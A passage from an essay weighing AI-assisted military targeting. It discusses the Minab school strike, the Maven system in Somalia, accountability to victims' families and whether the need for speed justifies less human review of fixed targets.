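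Minab is weak evidence against software, though, since stale information and disconnected databases could have caused the same disaster in 1995. Some targeting experts conclude from it that more automation is needed. The Decoder mentions automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, which might have shown that the building was a school. The relational view gives no reason to object to this. Software that prompts an officer to stop and look again gives him a chance to consider the people there, and if it can only delay or cancel attacks, it never kills anyone whom a human has not decided to kill.

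Software that proposes targets is harder to defend if it doesn't save lives. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. It found that harm increased after Maven was introduced, though other changes in the campaign may explain the increase. But an army that asks people to accept less human judgement in return for fewer deaths should be able to show that fewer people die.

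Families also struggle to find out who answers for an attack. More than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether software had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a human had checked it. According to Military Times, they were still waiting for an official explanation in late March. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in an American air strike in Iraq in 2024. According to CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, he is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI to help with targeting, and journalists and the monitoring group Airwars had to identify him. If an officer approved a strike only because the target was on the list, an army could name the officer and still be unable to give relatives the reasons that Sparrow thinks they are owed.

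Defenders of fast targeting say armies don't have time for more human judgement than this. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) describes how American planners, worried about China, increasingly treat speed as necessary for survival. These defenders may be right about air combat, or about a missile launcher that will drive away in four minutes. But the building at Minab had stood in the same place for years. If an officer had to study recent images of every fixed target for half an hour before anyone could attack it, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about one eight-hour shift for 63 officers.
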